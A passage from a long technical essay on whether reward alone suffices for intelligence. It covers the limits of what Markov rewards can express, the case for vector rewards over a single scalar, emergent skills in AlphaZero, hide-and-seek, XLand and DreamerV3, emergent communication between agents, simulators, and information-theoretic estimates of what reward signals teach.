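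A goal that satisfies these four axioms has a utility function u, which assigns each history a number so that the value of a lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. The reward for each step can then be the change in u that the step produces. For example, if the history has a utility of 0 at the start, 3 after breakfast and 5 after the washing-up, the reward for the washing-up is 2 and the rewards add up to 5. So the reward hypothesis holds for every such goal, provided the reward may depend on the whole history. However, computing that reward may require a complete record of the agent's life.

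Most RL methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action (or the latest state and action). This needs a fifth condition, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Adding the same first step to two possible futures may shrink the difference between them, by a factor that depends only on that step, but it may not reverse their order. A person who likes variety breaks it by wanting chocolate after an apple and an apple after chocolate. In symbols, the condition amounts to:

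u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here t is the first step, h is the rest of the history, r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1. The main theorem, which the team also formalized in the proof language Lean 4, is that a goal satisfies all five conditions exactly when some Markov reward and discount rank lotteries the same way the goal does. The preferences also determine the discount, so an engineer can't choose it for convenience. If doing something twice in a row is worth 1.9 times as much as doing it once, the discount for that step is 0.9.

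Recent work has mostly examined the effects of weakening the axioms. Engineers often give agents a bonus for acting unpredictably. This can make an agent prefer choosing randomly between two equally good actions to taking either one for certain, which appears to violate the independence axiom. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) removes the conflict by applying the axiom only to randomness in the environment, not to the agent's own.

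### A two-state task that no Markov reward expresses

Before this theorem existed, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had found a very small task that fails. Imagine a world with two states, Left and Right, and two actions, A and B. The agent starts in Left and moves to the other state after every step, whatever it does. Its task is to choose the same action always, and it doesn't matter which. (In the original version the agent must use each action in exactly one state, but swapping the names of the actions in Right turns one task into the other.)

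A Markov reward has four numbers to set: the rewards for A and B in Left, which I'll write as a and b here, and the rewards for A and B in Right, c and d. The first two steps then repeat forever, so comparing them is enough:

| Action in Left | Action in Right | Discounted reward over two steps |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | a + γc |
| B | B | b + γd |
| A | B | a + γd |
| B | A | b + γc |

The values of the two constant policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two mixed ones. If both constant policies are optimal, neither mixed policy can be better, and since the totals are equal, neither can be worse, so all four are optimal. A designer also can't make both constant policies just somewhat better than both mixed ones, because the totals would differ. Abel and colleagues show that changing the discount or the way the states connect doesn't help, because with a Markov reward,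 an action that is optimal in one state stays optimal whatever the agent does in the other.

A reward with one step of memory solves the problem. The agent receives 1 whenever it repeats its previous action and 0 otherwise. The constant policies receive 1 on every step after the first, which gives a return of 9 at γ = 0.9, and the mixed policies receive nothing. Adding the previous action to the state makes this reward Markov again but increases the number of states from two to four. The number of states grows quickly for goals that need more memory, since twenty yes-or-no events have more than a million possible histories. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives axioms for preferences over full histories and uses them as a basis for reducing what the agent has to keep track of.

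The two-state task isn't a rare exception. Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching Markov reward, and failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also found an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. However, the designer has to know the environment. Some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

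Still, the result is weaker than it may sound. A designer who wants a constant policy can get one by rewarding A, but can't also express that B would have been just as good. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal under some Markov reward. They think the ranking of all the other policies matters more, because real agents seldom find the optimal one, and this seems right. But Silver and colleagues never required a Markov reward. They define the reward as one of the environment's observations, which may depend on the entire history.

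### Risk and possibility

Suppose a robot can earn 5 for certain or take an even chance of 11 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected reward, 5.5, but a cautious owner would rather have the 5. Economists usually model caution with a utility that rises more slowly as the total grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

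Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't reproduce this utility, at least when γ is 0.5 or more. If two Markov rewards put all possible histories in the same order, their returns differ only by a change of scale and an added constant, and neither change makes an agent more cautious. The first 5 points add 2.24 to the square root but the next 5 add only 0.93, so the reward for the same event has to depend on how many points the robot already has. A running total would provide that information. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) develops methods for agents that carry such a total, which it calls a stock. Silver and colleagues say that a scalar reward can represent risk-averse utilities, and they are right if the reward may depend on the running total.

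Penalizing variance itself is harder to express as a reward. If a goal's score is the average minus four times the variance, a guaranteed 0 scores 0, a guaranteed 1 scores 1, and a coin toss between them scores −0.5. This ranking violates the independence axiom. The expected return of a coin toss always lies between the returns of its two outcomes, so no reward can rank the toss below both, even if the agent has perfect memory. Memory can still help the agent find the best policy in a particular case, and Bowling and colleagues use it this way for a similar example, but it can't make a reward reproduce the whole ranking.

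Skalse and Abate also describe what they call modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. Their example is the instruction that the agent should always be able to return to where it started. One robot exploring a building might enter a room whose door locks behind it, while another enters an identical room whose door doesn't lock. Only the first robot has disobeyed, but the two can have exactly the same history until one of them tries to leave.

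An ordinary reward can express the instruction for any one known building, because the designer can list the rooms that have a way back. No single reward can express it for every building, so the designer needs a map, which a learning agent is supposed to do without. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals, since their framework treats two policies as equally good if they produce the same histories. This may be the most troubling gap in practice, because people would very much want a powerful agent to avoid irreversible mistakes. Specialized algorithms exist for some modal tasks. An agent with a world model could also estimate whether it can get back, but a reward based on that estimate would be only as good as the model.

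### Conflicting objectives

An autonomous taxi should be safe, punctual and economical, and these aims conflict. Silver and colleagues said that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied directly in *Scalar reward is not enough* that a weighted sum can't pick out every reasonable compromise. They argue for vector rewards, which give the agent a separate number for each objective.

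Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and the third scores 4 on both. If the reward is a weighted sum of the two scores, with weights that add up to 1, the third way always earns 4, while the better of the other two always earns at least 5. No weights make the third way best, even though neither of the others beats it on both speed and comfort.

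The best choice depends on whether the passenger cares about each trip or about the average. Tossing a coin between the extremes gives an average of 5 for both speed and comfort, which beats the compromise. If each trip matters, the designer can set the reward at the end of the trip to the lower of the two scores, which gives 0 for either extreme and 4 for the compromise. This reward is a single number but not a weighted sum, so showing that linear weights fail doesn't by itself show that scalar rewards fail.

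The objection is stronger when the goal concerns averages. Someone who wants the lower of the two averages to be as high as possible ranks the coin toss above both extremes. No scalar reward can produce that ranking, for the same reason that none could penalize variance. Skalse and Abate proved that when a goal depends on the expected totals of several rewards, a Markov reward can express it only if some fixed weighted sum of those rewards does. Except in trivial cases, a Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities or the goal of maximizing one total while keeping another above a minimum.

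Several rewards together can express more than a single reward can. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that they can always separate an acceptable set of deterministic policies from the rest. In the two-state world, let the first reward be +1 for A in Left and −1 for A in Right, and let the second be its opposite. Both constant policies average zero on both rewards, while each mixed policy averages −0.5 on one of them. Requiring both averages to be at least zero therefore selects exactly the constant policies.

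Silver and colleagues regard multi-objective learning as a specialized problem. Vamplew and colleagues reply that scalar reward is the special case, because a scalar is a vector of length one. That is mathematically correct, but an agent can take only one action at a time, so an agent with twenty rewards still needs someone to supply a rule for choosing.

### Who sets the weights, and when

With a scalar reward, the engineers who design the system usually fix the trade-offs between goals before training begins. Vamplew and colleagues object that most of these engineers are not ethicists or lawyers and may not be responsible for how others use the system. The engineers also cannot foresee every conflict. For example, if a parrot gets loose in an automated factory, the control system may have to weigh an animal's safety against damaged products for the first time.

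Their alternative is to have the agent learn policies for many possible trade-offs. People then choose among these policies at deployment, review the results and choose again if necessary. They still have to make trade-offs, but they make them later and more visibly. The approach also helps explain failures, because a total reward of −3 doesn't show whether a taxi was late or wasted energy. The drawback is that the agent has to learn many policies where one might have been enough.

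Most work on training language models for several objectives still combines the rewards into one number, according to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026). *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) adjusts the weight on each reward during training and reports better trade-offs in fewer steps than with fixed weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) studies using small sets of models to serve users who weight the objectives differently.

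*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) argues that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and that two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank policies in the same way. On this view, reward is one language for writing down preferences, popular largely because it makes computation easy. The paper lists several more expressive languages, including average rewards, constraints and small programs that produce rewards, and leaves open which axioms a goal should satisfy.

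### Whether these limits affect intelligence

Nearly all of these limits concern which goals people can give an agent. The reward-is-enough hypothesis doesn't require every goal to be expressible as a reward, and the pebble collector's reward satisfies all five conditions. An agent that became intelligent by collecting pebbles might understand absolute priorities, perhaps because it had to negotiate with people who held them, but its designers still couldn't give it such a priority by adjusting a Markov reward.

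Vamplew and colleagues do make some claims about intelligence itself. They accept that scalar reward could produce knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language, but doubt that it accounts for subtler uses of language, such as persuading someone while keeping their trust. Their doubt isn't convincing, because a salesperson who cared only about lifetime commissions would have good reason to keep customers' trust while persuading them, since a customer who feels cheated doesn't come back.

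Vamplew and colleagues' evidence from biology has a similar weakness. Animals have separate drives for food, water and avoiding pain, and the relative value of each changes with circumstances. But an animal's body is part of its environment, so a single reward can be larger for water when the animal is thirsty. They also describe evolution as optimizing one objective, reproductive fitness, and producing creatures with many objectives. They recognize that an artificial agent might likewise develop its own internal rewards, but make the quite plausible engineering argument that building them in would be more practical.

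Their point about new tasks is stronger. If the reward changes, an agent that has learned only about the old total has little knowledge it can reuse, whereas one that has learned about each component can adapt almost immediately. Silver and colleagues can reply that their agent may learn from all its observations, so a taxi could track time and energy separately. Reward would then still be the agent's only objective, but not its only learning signal.

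The expected sum of rewards may also be the wrong measure for an agent that never stops learning. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) list it, along with the focus on optimal policies, among four standard foundations of the field that they consider antithetical to continual learning. This criticism bears more directly on Silver and colleagues' hypothesis than the expressivity theorems do, because they imagine general intelligence emerging over one long and varied life. Bowling and Elelimy question what such an agent should maximize while it learns, but they don't show that an agent maximizing the expected sum of rewards would fail to become intelligent.

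## What reward has taught agents in rich environments

Nobody has yet run the experiment that Silver and colleagues imagine, in which one agent with one reward becomes generally intelligent over a single long life. But researchers have used reward to train many agents in smaller worlds, and some learned skills that their designers had not specified. How far this supports the hypothesis depends on how rich those worlds were and how much the designers had built in.

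### What makes an environment rich

Silver and colleagues often use the word "rich" but never formally define it. They come closest when they write that in rich environments the knowledge an agent might need far exceeds its capacity. A person may be born in the Arctic or in Africa, take up hunting or farming, face locusts or war, or go blind. No brain could hold the knowledge all these lives require, so each person has to learn what their own life requires. Khurram Javed and Sutton expressed much the same idea as a ratio in 2024. Their big world hypothesis, which *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) quotes, is that in many decision problems the agent is "orders of magnitude smaller than the environment".

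A rich environment needs variety as well as size. There has to be more to know than the agent can store, and getting a high reward has to take many different abilities. Go has about 10^170 legal positions, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, as Huang and Lin point out in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. No agent could store a good move for each position, yet Silver and colleagues call Go a simple environment. This seems right, because a Go player never has to carry anything, find food or persuade anyone. Hidden information, chance, other agents and change over time all tend to make an environment richer.

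The hypothesis is hard to test because it requires a varied environment. If an agent fails to develop some ability, a defender can always reply that its environment wasn't rich enough. Silver and colleagues decline to say which environment would produce the most intelligence, because they expect some form of it to emerge whatever the details, much as human brains develop sophisticated abilities in any culture. This partly supports Roitblat's complaint in TechTalks that the hypothesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless." A proper test would fix the environment and a single reward beforehand, define that reward without reference to the abilities in question, and exclude human demonstrations and text. The experimenters would then see which abilities emerged. The best-known experiments each meet some of these conditions.

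### AlphaZero

AlphaZero does well on two of these counts because it learned without human games and had a very simple reward. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) started with a neural network whose parameters were random. As the program played against itself, training adjusted the network to predict the winner more accurately and to propose the moves that its search had favoured.

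AlphaZero's chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, on about 5,000 specialized chips. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs of the time, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, a champion shogi (Japanese chess) program, and 61% of its Go games against its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero.

Earlier Go researchers split the game into parts and gave each part its own method. They treated openings as sequences to memorize, good shape as pattern recognition, tactics as local search and endgames as a branch of mathematics. Getting the parts to work together was very difficult. Silver and colleagues stress that AlphaZero learned all of them together, along with things researchers had never managed to formalize, such as balancing territory against influence. In chess, the same algorithm learned about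 king safety and the mobility of pieces. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) confirmed some of this in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* by showing that many concepts human players use, such as an advantage in material, could be read from the network's internal activity, although no one had programmed them in.

None of this knowledge carried over between games. Each game needed its own network, and the one that had mastered chess couldn't play shogi. The rules the designers supplied also gave the search a perfect simulator, and self-play provided an opponent always about as good as the learner.

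Learning from self-play can leave gaps in an agent's skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program modeled on AlphaZero. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, yet human amateurs could beat it. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring, a danger KataGo failed to notice until too late. People learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help. KataGo had presumably met few such positions when playing against itself, so its reward had done little to train it to handle them.

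### Hide-and-seek

Board games have fixed rules and pieces that stay where the players put them. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, used a simulated physical world with walls, ramps and boxes. Two small teams at OpenAI's virtual playground played hide-and-seek. At each step the hiders got +1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. Nobody got a reward for touching an object, but the agents learned to use objects anyway:

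| Games played so far | What the agents had learned |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters out of boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers push ramps against the shelters and climb over |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps away and lock them in place first |
| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock every box before building |

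The researchers had expected the sequence to end with the locked ramps. Riding on boxes worked because agents could push themselves along even when standing on something, a quirk of the simulator that its builders had not meant to be useful. Each new strategy changed the problem for the other team, so the task became harder without anyone redesigning the environment. This is probably the best evidence that a simple reward can lead to abilities nobody specified.

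But the agents' understanding of their tools was narrow. The researchers gave them five new tasks in the same physical world. Experience of hide-and-seek helped with three, including one that required placing boxes on marked spots. It didn't help with the other two, one of which was to build a shelter around a cylinder, even though the agents had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. They also had a lot of help. They received the positions of visible objects as numbers, so they didn't have to learn to see, and they could grab or lock an object with a single action. They still learned very slowly, since a child playing five-minute games without sleep would need about 3,600 years to play 380 million of them.

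### XLand and the adaptive agent

An agent that practises one game may get good only at that game. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team tried to prevent this by varying the game. In XLand, a three-dimensional world generated by a program, agents had to reach goals such as standing near a purple cube while keeping an opponent away from something else. The last generation of agents trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million different tasks. It could then make some progress on nearly all the new test tasks, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. When an agent didn't know what to do, it would often move objects around until something produced a reward, and then stop.

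This is crude experimentation, and the team's next agent, AdA, was much better at it. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) added hidden rules about what happens when objects touch. In one task, the agent had to hold a black cube that didn't exist at the start. Bringing the right two objects together created the cube, but a wrong pair vanished, so the agent had to find the right pair and remember it for the next attempt. AdA could work out new tasks like this within a few attempts, about as fast as human players. It adapted by using its memory of what had just happened, without any change to its network. It had learned to do this because training gave it several attempts at each task.

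AdA's quick adaptation is impressive, but it does not quite support the picture of one reward in one varied life. The designers wrote a language for describing goals, and a program chose tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. Even if all of this is described as a single reward for achieving whatever goal is displayed, the variety comes from the people who designed the space of goals. The agents could adapt only to the kinds of tasks XLand contains. They had no reason, for example, to learn a human language or follow a plan for a week.

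### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft, a commercial game in which players dig and build in a landscape of blocks, wasn't designed for training agents. To get a diamond, a player has to cut wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to mine stone, make a better pickaxe and complete several more stages. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues reported that their DreamerV3 agent was the first to do this from scratch without human demonstrations. Every agent they trained found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play. The same algorithm, with the same settings, also learned more than 150 other tasks.

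The reward gave more guidance than the headline result suggests. In each half-hour episode, the agent got +1 the first time it reached each of twelve milestones, including the first log, the crafting table, each pickaxe and the diamond. These are roughly the steps needed to get a diamond. On average the agent reached about nine of the twelve, so finding a diamond was still unusual. The team also let the agent craft items with a single action and made blocks break faster, because an agent that acts partly at random seldom holds a button down long enough to break them. A test closer to the pebble example would reward the agent only for diamonds.

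In Minecraft, DreamerV3 had to explore, find its way around caves and stay alive without being taught how. It didn't learn to farm or build anything elaborate, although the game allows both, because the milestones didn't require either. DreamerV3 also learned a world model, so reward was not its only learning signal.

More recent agents in virtual worlds have mostly moved away from learning from reward alone. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), got diamonds in Minecraft without playing the real game during training, but it learned from recordings of human players. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), which follows spoken or written instructions in many different games, is built around Gemini, a model pretrained on human data. Both can do things that the older agents couldn't, but they provide little evidence about what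 reward can teach by itself, so the older experiments are still more relevant to the hypothesis.

### Language

None of these agents learned to talk, but most had no way to send each other messages, so the reward isn't necessarily the reason. Other researchers have tested agents that had both a message channel and a reason to use it.

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2017), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two agents play a guessing game. The sender saw two photographs, knew which one was the target, and sent one symbol from a fixed list. The symbols had no meaning at the start. The receiver saw the symbol and the same two photographs and chose a photograph, and both agents were rewarded if it chose the target. They soon succeeded almost every time. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, questioned whether such agents had invented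 words for things like cats and cars. They found that agents trained on photographs in a similar game could still communicate successfully about images of random noise. The agents' symbols seem to have referred to low-level visual details instead of objects.

Human languages also combine words, so anyone who understands "red square" and "blue circle" can understand "blue square". Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, tested whether agents would do the same, using 64 objects that differed in shape, colour and style. One agent saw an object and the other asked about two of its properties. With plenty of symbols available, the agents got perfect scores on familiar objects by giving each its own code, but only about a quarter of their answers about new objects were correct. When the researchers cut the number of symbols and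 took away the answering agent's memory of earlier rounds, that agent had to use a symbol for each property, and about three quarters of the answers about new objects were correct.

Frequent words tend to be short in every well-studied language, but codes that agents invent can have the opposite pattern. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found that their agents used the longest messages for the most frequent inputs, because long messages carried no penalty and were easier for the listener to tell apart. When the researchers penalized length, the pattern became more like the human one.

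These results are consistent with the hypothesis but offer it little support, because the agents developed only the small amount of language they needed to get the reward. Codes seem to become more language-like when there is pressure on the speakers and listeners, such as limited memory, a penalty for talking, or new learners who have to pick up the code. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, found that codes became more structured when they periodically replaced the listener with a new one. Proponents of the hypothesis can count all of these pressures as features of the environment, but then someone has to know which features to include.

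The codes are tiny compared with any human language. They cover a handful of topics, which the experimenters chose, and no agent has used one to tell a story, make a promise or argue about what a word means. Huang and Lin, whose firm has invested in Silver's new company, expect an agent that learns only from its own experience to have the potential to rediscover language and then go beyond it, but the published experiments are very far from either result.

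An agent could instead learn an existing language by living among people, as Silver and colleagues suggest. A child does this in a few years, but if an agent needed as many conversations as the hide-and-seek players needed games, people could not provide enough of them. Simulated speakers could take their place, but the only convincing ones are language models. These learned from human text, so the agent would still be learning indirectly from human data.

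### Built worlds and the real one

The same difficulty arises for everything else an agent might learn. The real world is rich enough, but it can't be sped up, and mistakes in it can do damage. A simulator can run fast and in thousands of copies, but someone has to build it.

Sutton and his former student Javed doubt that people can make a good enough simulator. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, an interview about their company Oak Lab, Sutton says it is obvious that the world is massively more complex than any agent, because it contains many other agents. A simulator is a little program, so it produces a small world. It leaves out the friction and wear in a particular robot's motors and the thoughts of the investors in front of Sutton. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Generating training data for it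 would first require experts who knew what the right data were, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that several newer self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and then adjust their systems for real roads, apparently with good results. Javed asked how many engineers it took to build the simulation, and supposed that they fixed it each time it failed to match the road. If so, the engineers were learning from the real world for the car. Javed accepts that simulation is useful, but wants the agent to learn its own simulator from experience so that it can correct the simulator when a prediction is wrong.

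*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts the big world hypothesis with the more optimistic platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024), which holds that different neural networks converge on the same underlying model of reality as they improve. If so, a learned simulator might eventually become accurate enough that agents trained inside it could work outside it without further learning. If the big world hypothesis is right, an agent would always have to decide what to remember and what to forget. Most people would agree that the big world hypothesis describes most real problems today. Javed and Sutton think this will remain true however much computing power grows, presumably in part because the other agents in the world will grow too. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) develops a version of the hypothesis in which the agent is itself part of the world's computation,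 so making the agent larger doesn't let it catch up with the world.

The big world hypothesis gives good reason to think that an agent trained in a simulator will have to keep learning once it leaves. It gives less reason to think that a simulated world couldn't produce general intelligence. To do so, the simulated world would have to be big compared with the agent, but not as big as the real world. Sutton's reason for thinking that the world is big would also apply to a simulation with enough other learning agents. Hide-and-seek worked roughly this way. But such agents may become experts mainly on each other, as KataGo did on itself and the guessing-game agents did on their private codes.

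Building a suitable world is itself a research problem. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Need for a Big World Simulator* that existing test worlds for continual learning change in unnatural ways and don't really make the agent small compared with its surroundings. They propose two formal criteria for designing better worlds, which should capture the complexity of practical problems and still be small enough for quick experiments.

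Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, seems more willing than Sutton to rely on built worlds. Huang and Lin describe its planned agent as learning without pretraining or imitation "in a world built to teach it". Another investor, Lightspeed, refers to interaction with "engineering environments" on its page *Ineffable Intelligence*. NVIDIA, which is working with the company on hardware and software, expects AI to move towards "models that learn through simulation and experience" and says that this experience will be quite distinct from human language. Since the agent generates its own data, the system has to act, observe, score and update in a tight loop, which puts more strain on memory and on the connections between chips than pretraining does. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* that Wojciech Czarnecki will lead the science team. His background also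 fits this approach, since he worked at DeepMind on teams of agents that learned to play capture the flag in a three-dimensional virtual world. It is unclear from these statements who will build the worlds or what will be in them.

AI may end up building many of these environments. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's latest world simulator, which generates interactive scenes in real time, with sound, physics and natural human movement. Such a system could provide far more variety than engineers writing each world by hand. But it is steered by Gemini models, which learned from human data. An agent trained in Genie 4 could therefore absorb much of what people know without ever seeing a human demonstration. Its success would be weaker evidence for the hypothesis than that of AlphaZero, whose environment consisted of the rules of a game.

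## Whether reward teaches enough without prediction and world models

The hide-and-seek agents played hundreds of millions of games to learn a few strategies. Critics of reinforcement learning explain this slow learning by arguing that an agent can learn only so much from a reward, which is a single number and often infrequent. They think most of what an intelligent agent knows has to come from predicting what it observes, and that reward does little more than direct that knowledge toward a goal.

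### How much information a reward carries

Suppose an agent must pass through twelve rooms in a row, each with ten doors, and only one sequence of doors leads to a prize. The rooms look alike, so the agent finds out only at the end whether all twelve choices were correct. An agent that picks doors at random wins on average once in 10^12 tries, which would take about 32,000 years at one try per second.

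Information theory puts a number on how much a result teaches. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it succeeded provides on average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A success-or-failure reward gives the agent at most 1 bit of information per try on average, when its chance of success, p, is 0.5. When p is 0.001, the reward gives about 0.011 bits, because the agent nearly always fails and already expected to. In the building, where a random agent has a one-in-a-trillion chance of choosing all 12 doors correctly, the reward gives about 4 × 10^−11 bits per try. Telling the agent which doors to take would give it 12 × log₂ 10, or about 40 bits, at once. The random agent would get about the same amount of information from its rewards over a trillion tries.

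A system that learns to predict text gets much more information per token than one that learns only from reward. Suppose an untrained language model considers all 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary equally likely. Seeing the actual next token gives it log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. If it had to guess the token and learned only whether the guess was right, it would get about 0.00018 bits on average. The gain from prediction shrinks as the model improves. If it already gave the right token a probability of one quarter, seeing that token gives it only 2 bits. But it still gets some information from almost every token, while a model learning from reward may write thousands of tokens before it receives any reward.

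It is harder to say how much of this a model keeps. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that GPT-4 has about 10^12 parameters and trained on about 10^13 tokens, which would give it room to store about 3 bits per token.

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) makes the same comparison for the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. A reward at the end of an episode provides roughly one bit, however long the episode is. When episodes run to thousands of tokens, a model therefore absorbs about a thousandth as much information per token from RL as from supervised learning. In one experiment, a model trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards supplied about 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, made 5.3 million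 attempts in training, so on the same assumption its rewards supplied about two thirds of a megabyte.

If RL provides so little information, a model shouldn't need much room to store what it learns. The team tested this by freezing a model with 8 billion parameters and training only an add-on with about 3 million. RL worked as well this way as when it trained the whole model, but supervised training worked less well once the dataset was too large for the add-on to store.

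None of this measures how useful a bit is. Much of what a language model learns from text is about spelling, names and the habits of particular writers, while a reward is about whether the agent did what its designers wanted. In Thinking Machines Lab's larger experiments, models that received so little information still began to backtrack and check their own work. However, these models had already learned from an enormous amount of text. Reward may have mostly made them use good habits they already had more often, and the agent in the building has no such habits.

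### LeCun's cake

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has made this argument with a picture of a cake. The sponge is self-supervised learning, in which a machine predicts any part of its input from the rest. Supervised learning from human labels is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. LeCun (2022) put numbers on the layers in slides for a talk to physicists, and they fit alongside the calculations above:

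| What the learner finds out | Information |
|---|---|
| Whether a random try in the building won | About 4 × 10^−11 bits |
| Whether an attempt succeeded, at odds of 1 in 1,000 | About 0.011 bits |
| Whether an attempt succeeded, at even odds | 1 bit |
| The next token, for an untrained model | About 16.6 bits |
| A human label, by LeCun's estimate | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Future frames of a video, by LeCun's estimate | Millions of bits |

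The last row overstates how much useful information prediction provides, because most of the bits in a video describe details such as the exact movement of leaves, which no agent needs and no model can predict. LeCun agrees, and his own design deliberately discards most of this detail. Reward should be compared only with the useful part of what a model learns from prediction, and nobody knows how large that part is. It is probably still much larger than the few bits from reward, but LeCun's cake analogy exaggerates the difference.

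### What value functions and learned models add

Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn from value estimates and from predictions of what it observes. How much this helps depends on what the agent can see.

A value function helps a great deal once the agent in the building has won the prize, because the high value of the last room then spreads back to the first, as it did along the corridor. Before the first win, every estimate is zero and the agent correctly predicts no reward, so it has no prediction errors with which to update its estimates.

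If wrong doors instead lead straight back to the entrance, the reward contains no more information than before, and an agent that picks doors at random still wins only once in 10^12 tries. But each wrong door now has a visible consequence, so an agent that remembers where the doors lead and prefers doors it hasn't tried makes 54 mistakes on average and wins on about its 55th try.

The drop from a trillion tries to 55 comes entirely from observation. Silver and colleagues can cite this as proof that an agent with a poor reward can still learn well, but their critics can reply that the agent did nearly all its learning before it received any reward. Prediction isn't enough here either, because the agent also needs an incentive to explore, like the small bonus for neglected actions that Sutton and Barto gave their maze agent. In the original building, where a wrong door looks like a right one,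 observations don't help, and the practical remedy is for a human to show the agent the way.

### Where Dreamer's knowledge comes from

DreamerV3, the agent that found diamonds in Minecraft, allows a more realistic test because it learns from both prediction and reward. Its world model compresses each image into a short code and predicts the next code from the current one and the agent's action. It also learns to reconstruct the image from the code and to predict the reward. Two other networks, a critic and an actor, learn entirely from 16-step futures that the world model generates. The critic estimates the return, and the actor learns to choose actions that raise it.

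In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, the preprint of their *Nature* paper, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) tested which training signal makes Dreamer's codes useful. They trained two altered versions of the agent on 14 varied tasks. In the first, errors in predicting reward and value no longer changed the codes, so the agent learned them by predicting and reconstructing what it saw. In the second, errors in reconstructing images no longer changed the codes, so they depended much more on reward. Removing the reconstruction signal did much more harm, and the team concluded that Dreamer's performance depends mostly on its unsupervised objective.

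An earlier version of the agent gave a more mixed result. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), preventing reward from shaping the codes improved performance on 15 Atari games, worsened it on 22 and made no difference on 18. The paper suggests that codes that aren't specific to past rewards may generalize better to new situations.

These experiments remove reward only from the part of the agent that represents the world. The actor and critic still learned from reward, so the results are not evidence against reward as the agent's objective. The ablation may also overstate how much reconstruction matters, because Hafner's team built Dreamer around it, and a system designed from the start to work without it might do better. *MuDreamer* (2024), a variant of Dreamer, learns a predictive world model without reconstructing images, which shows that prediction does not require reconstruction.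 The ablation is mainly evidence against relying on reward to shape this particular agent's representations.

### MuZero's model of what matters

MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, comes much closer to learning from reward alone. AlphaZero needed the rules of each game to search ahead. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), including Silver, removed the rules and had MuZero learn its own model instead.

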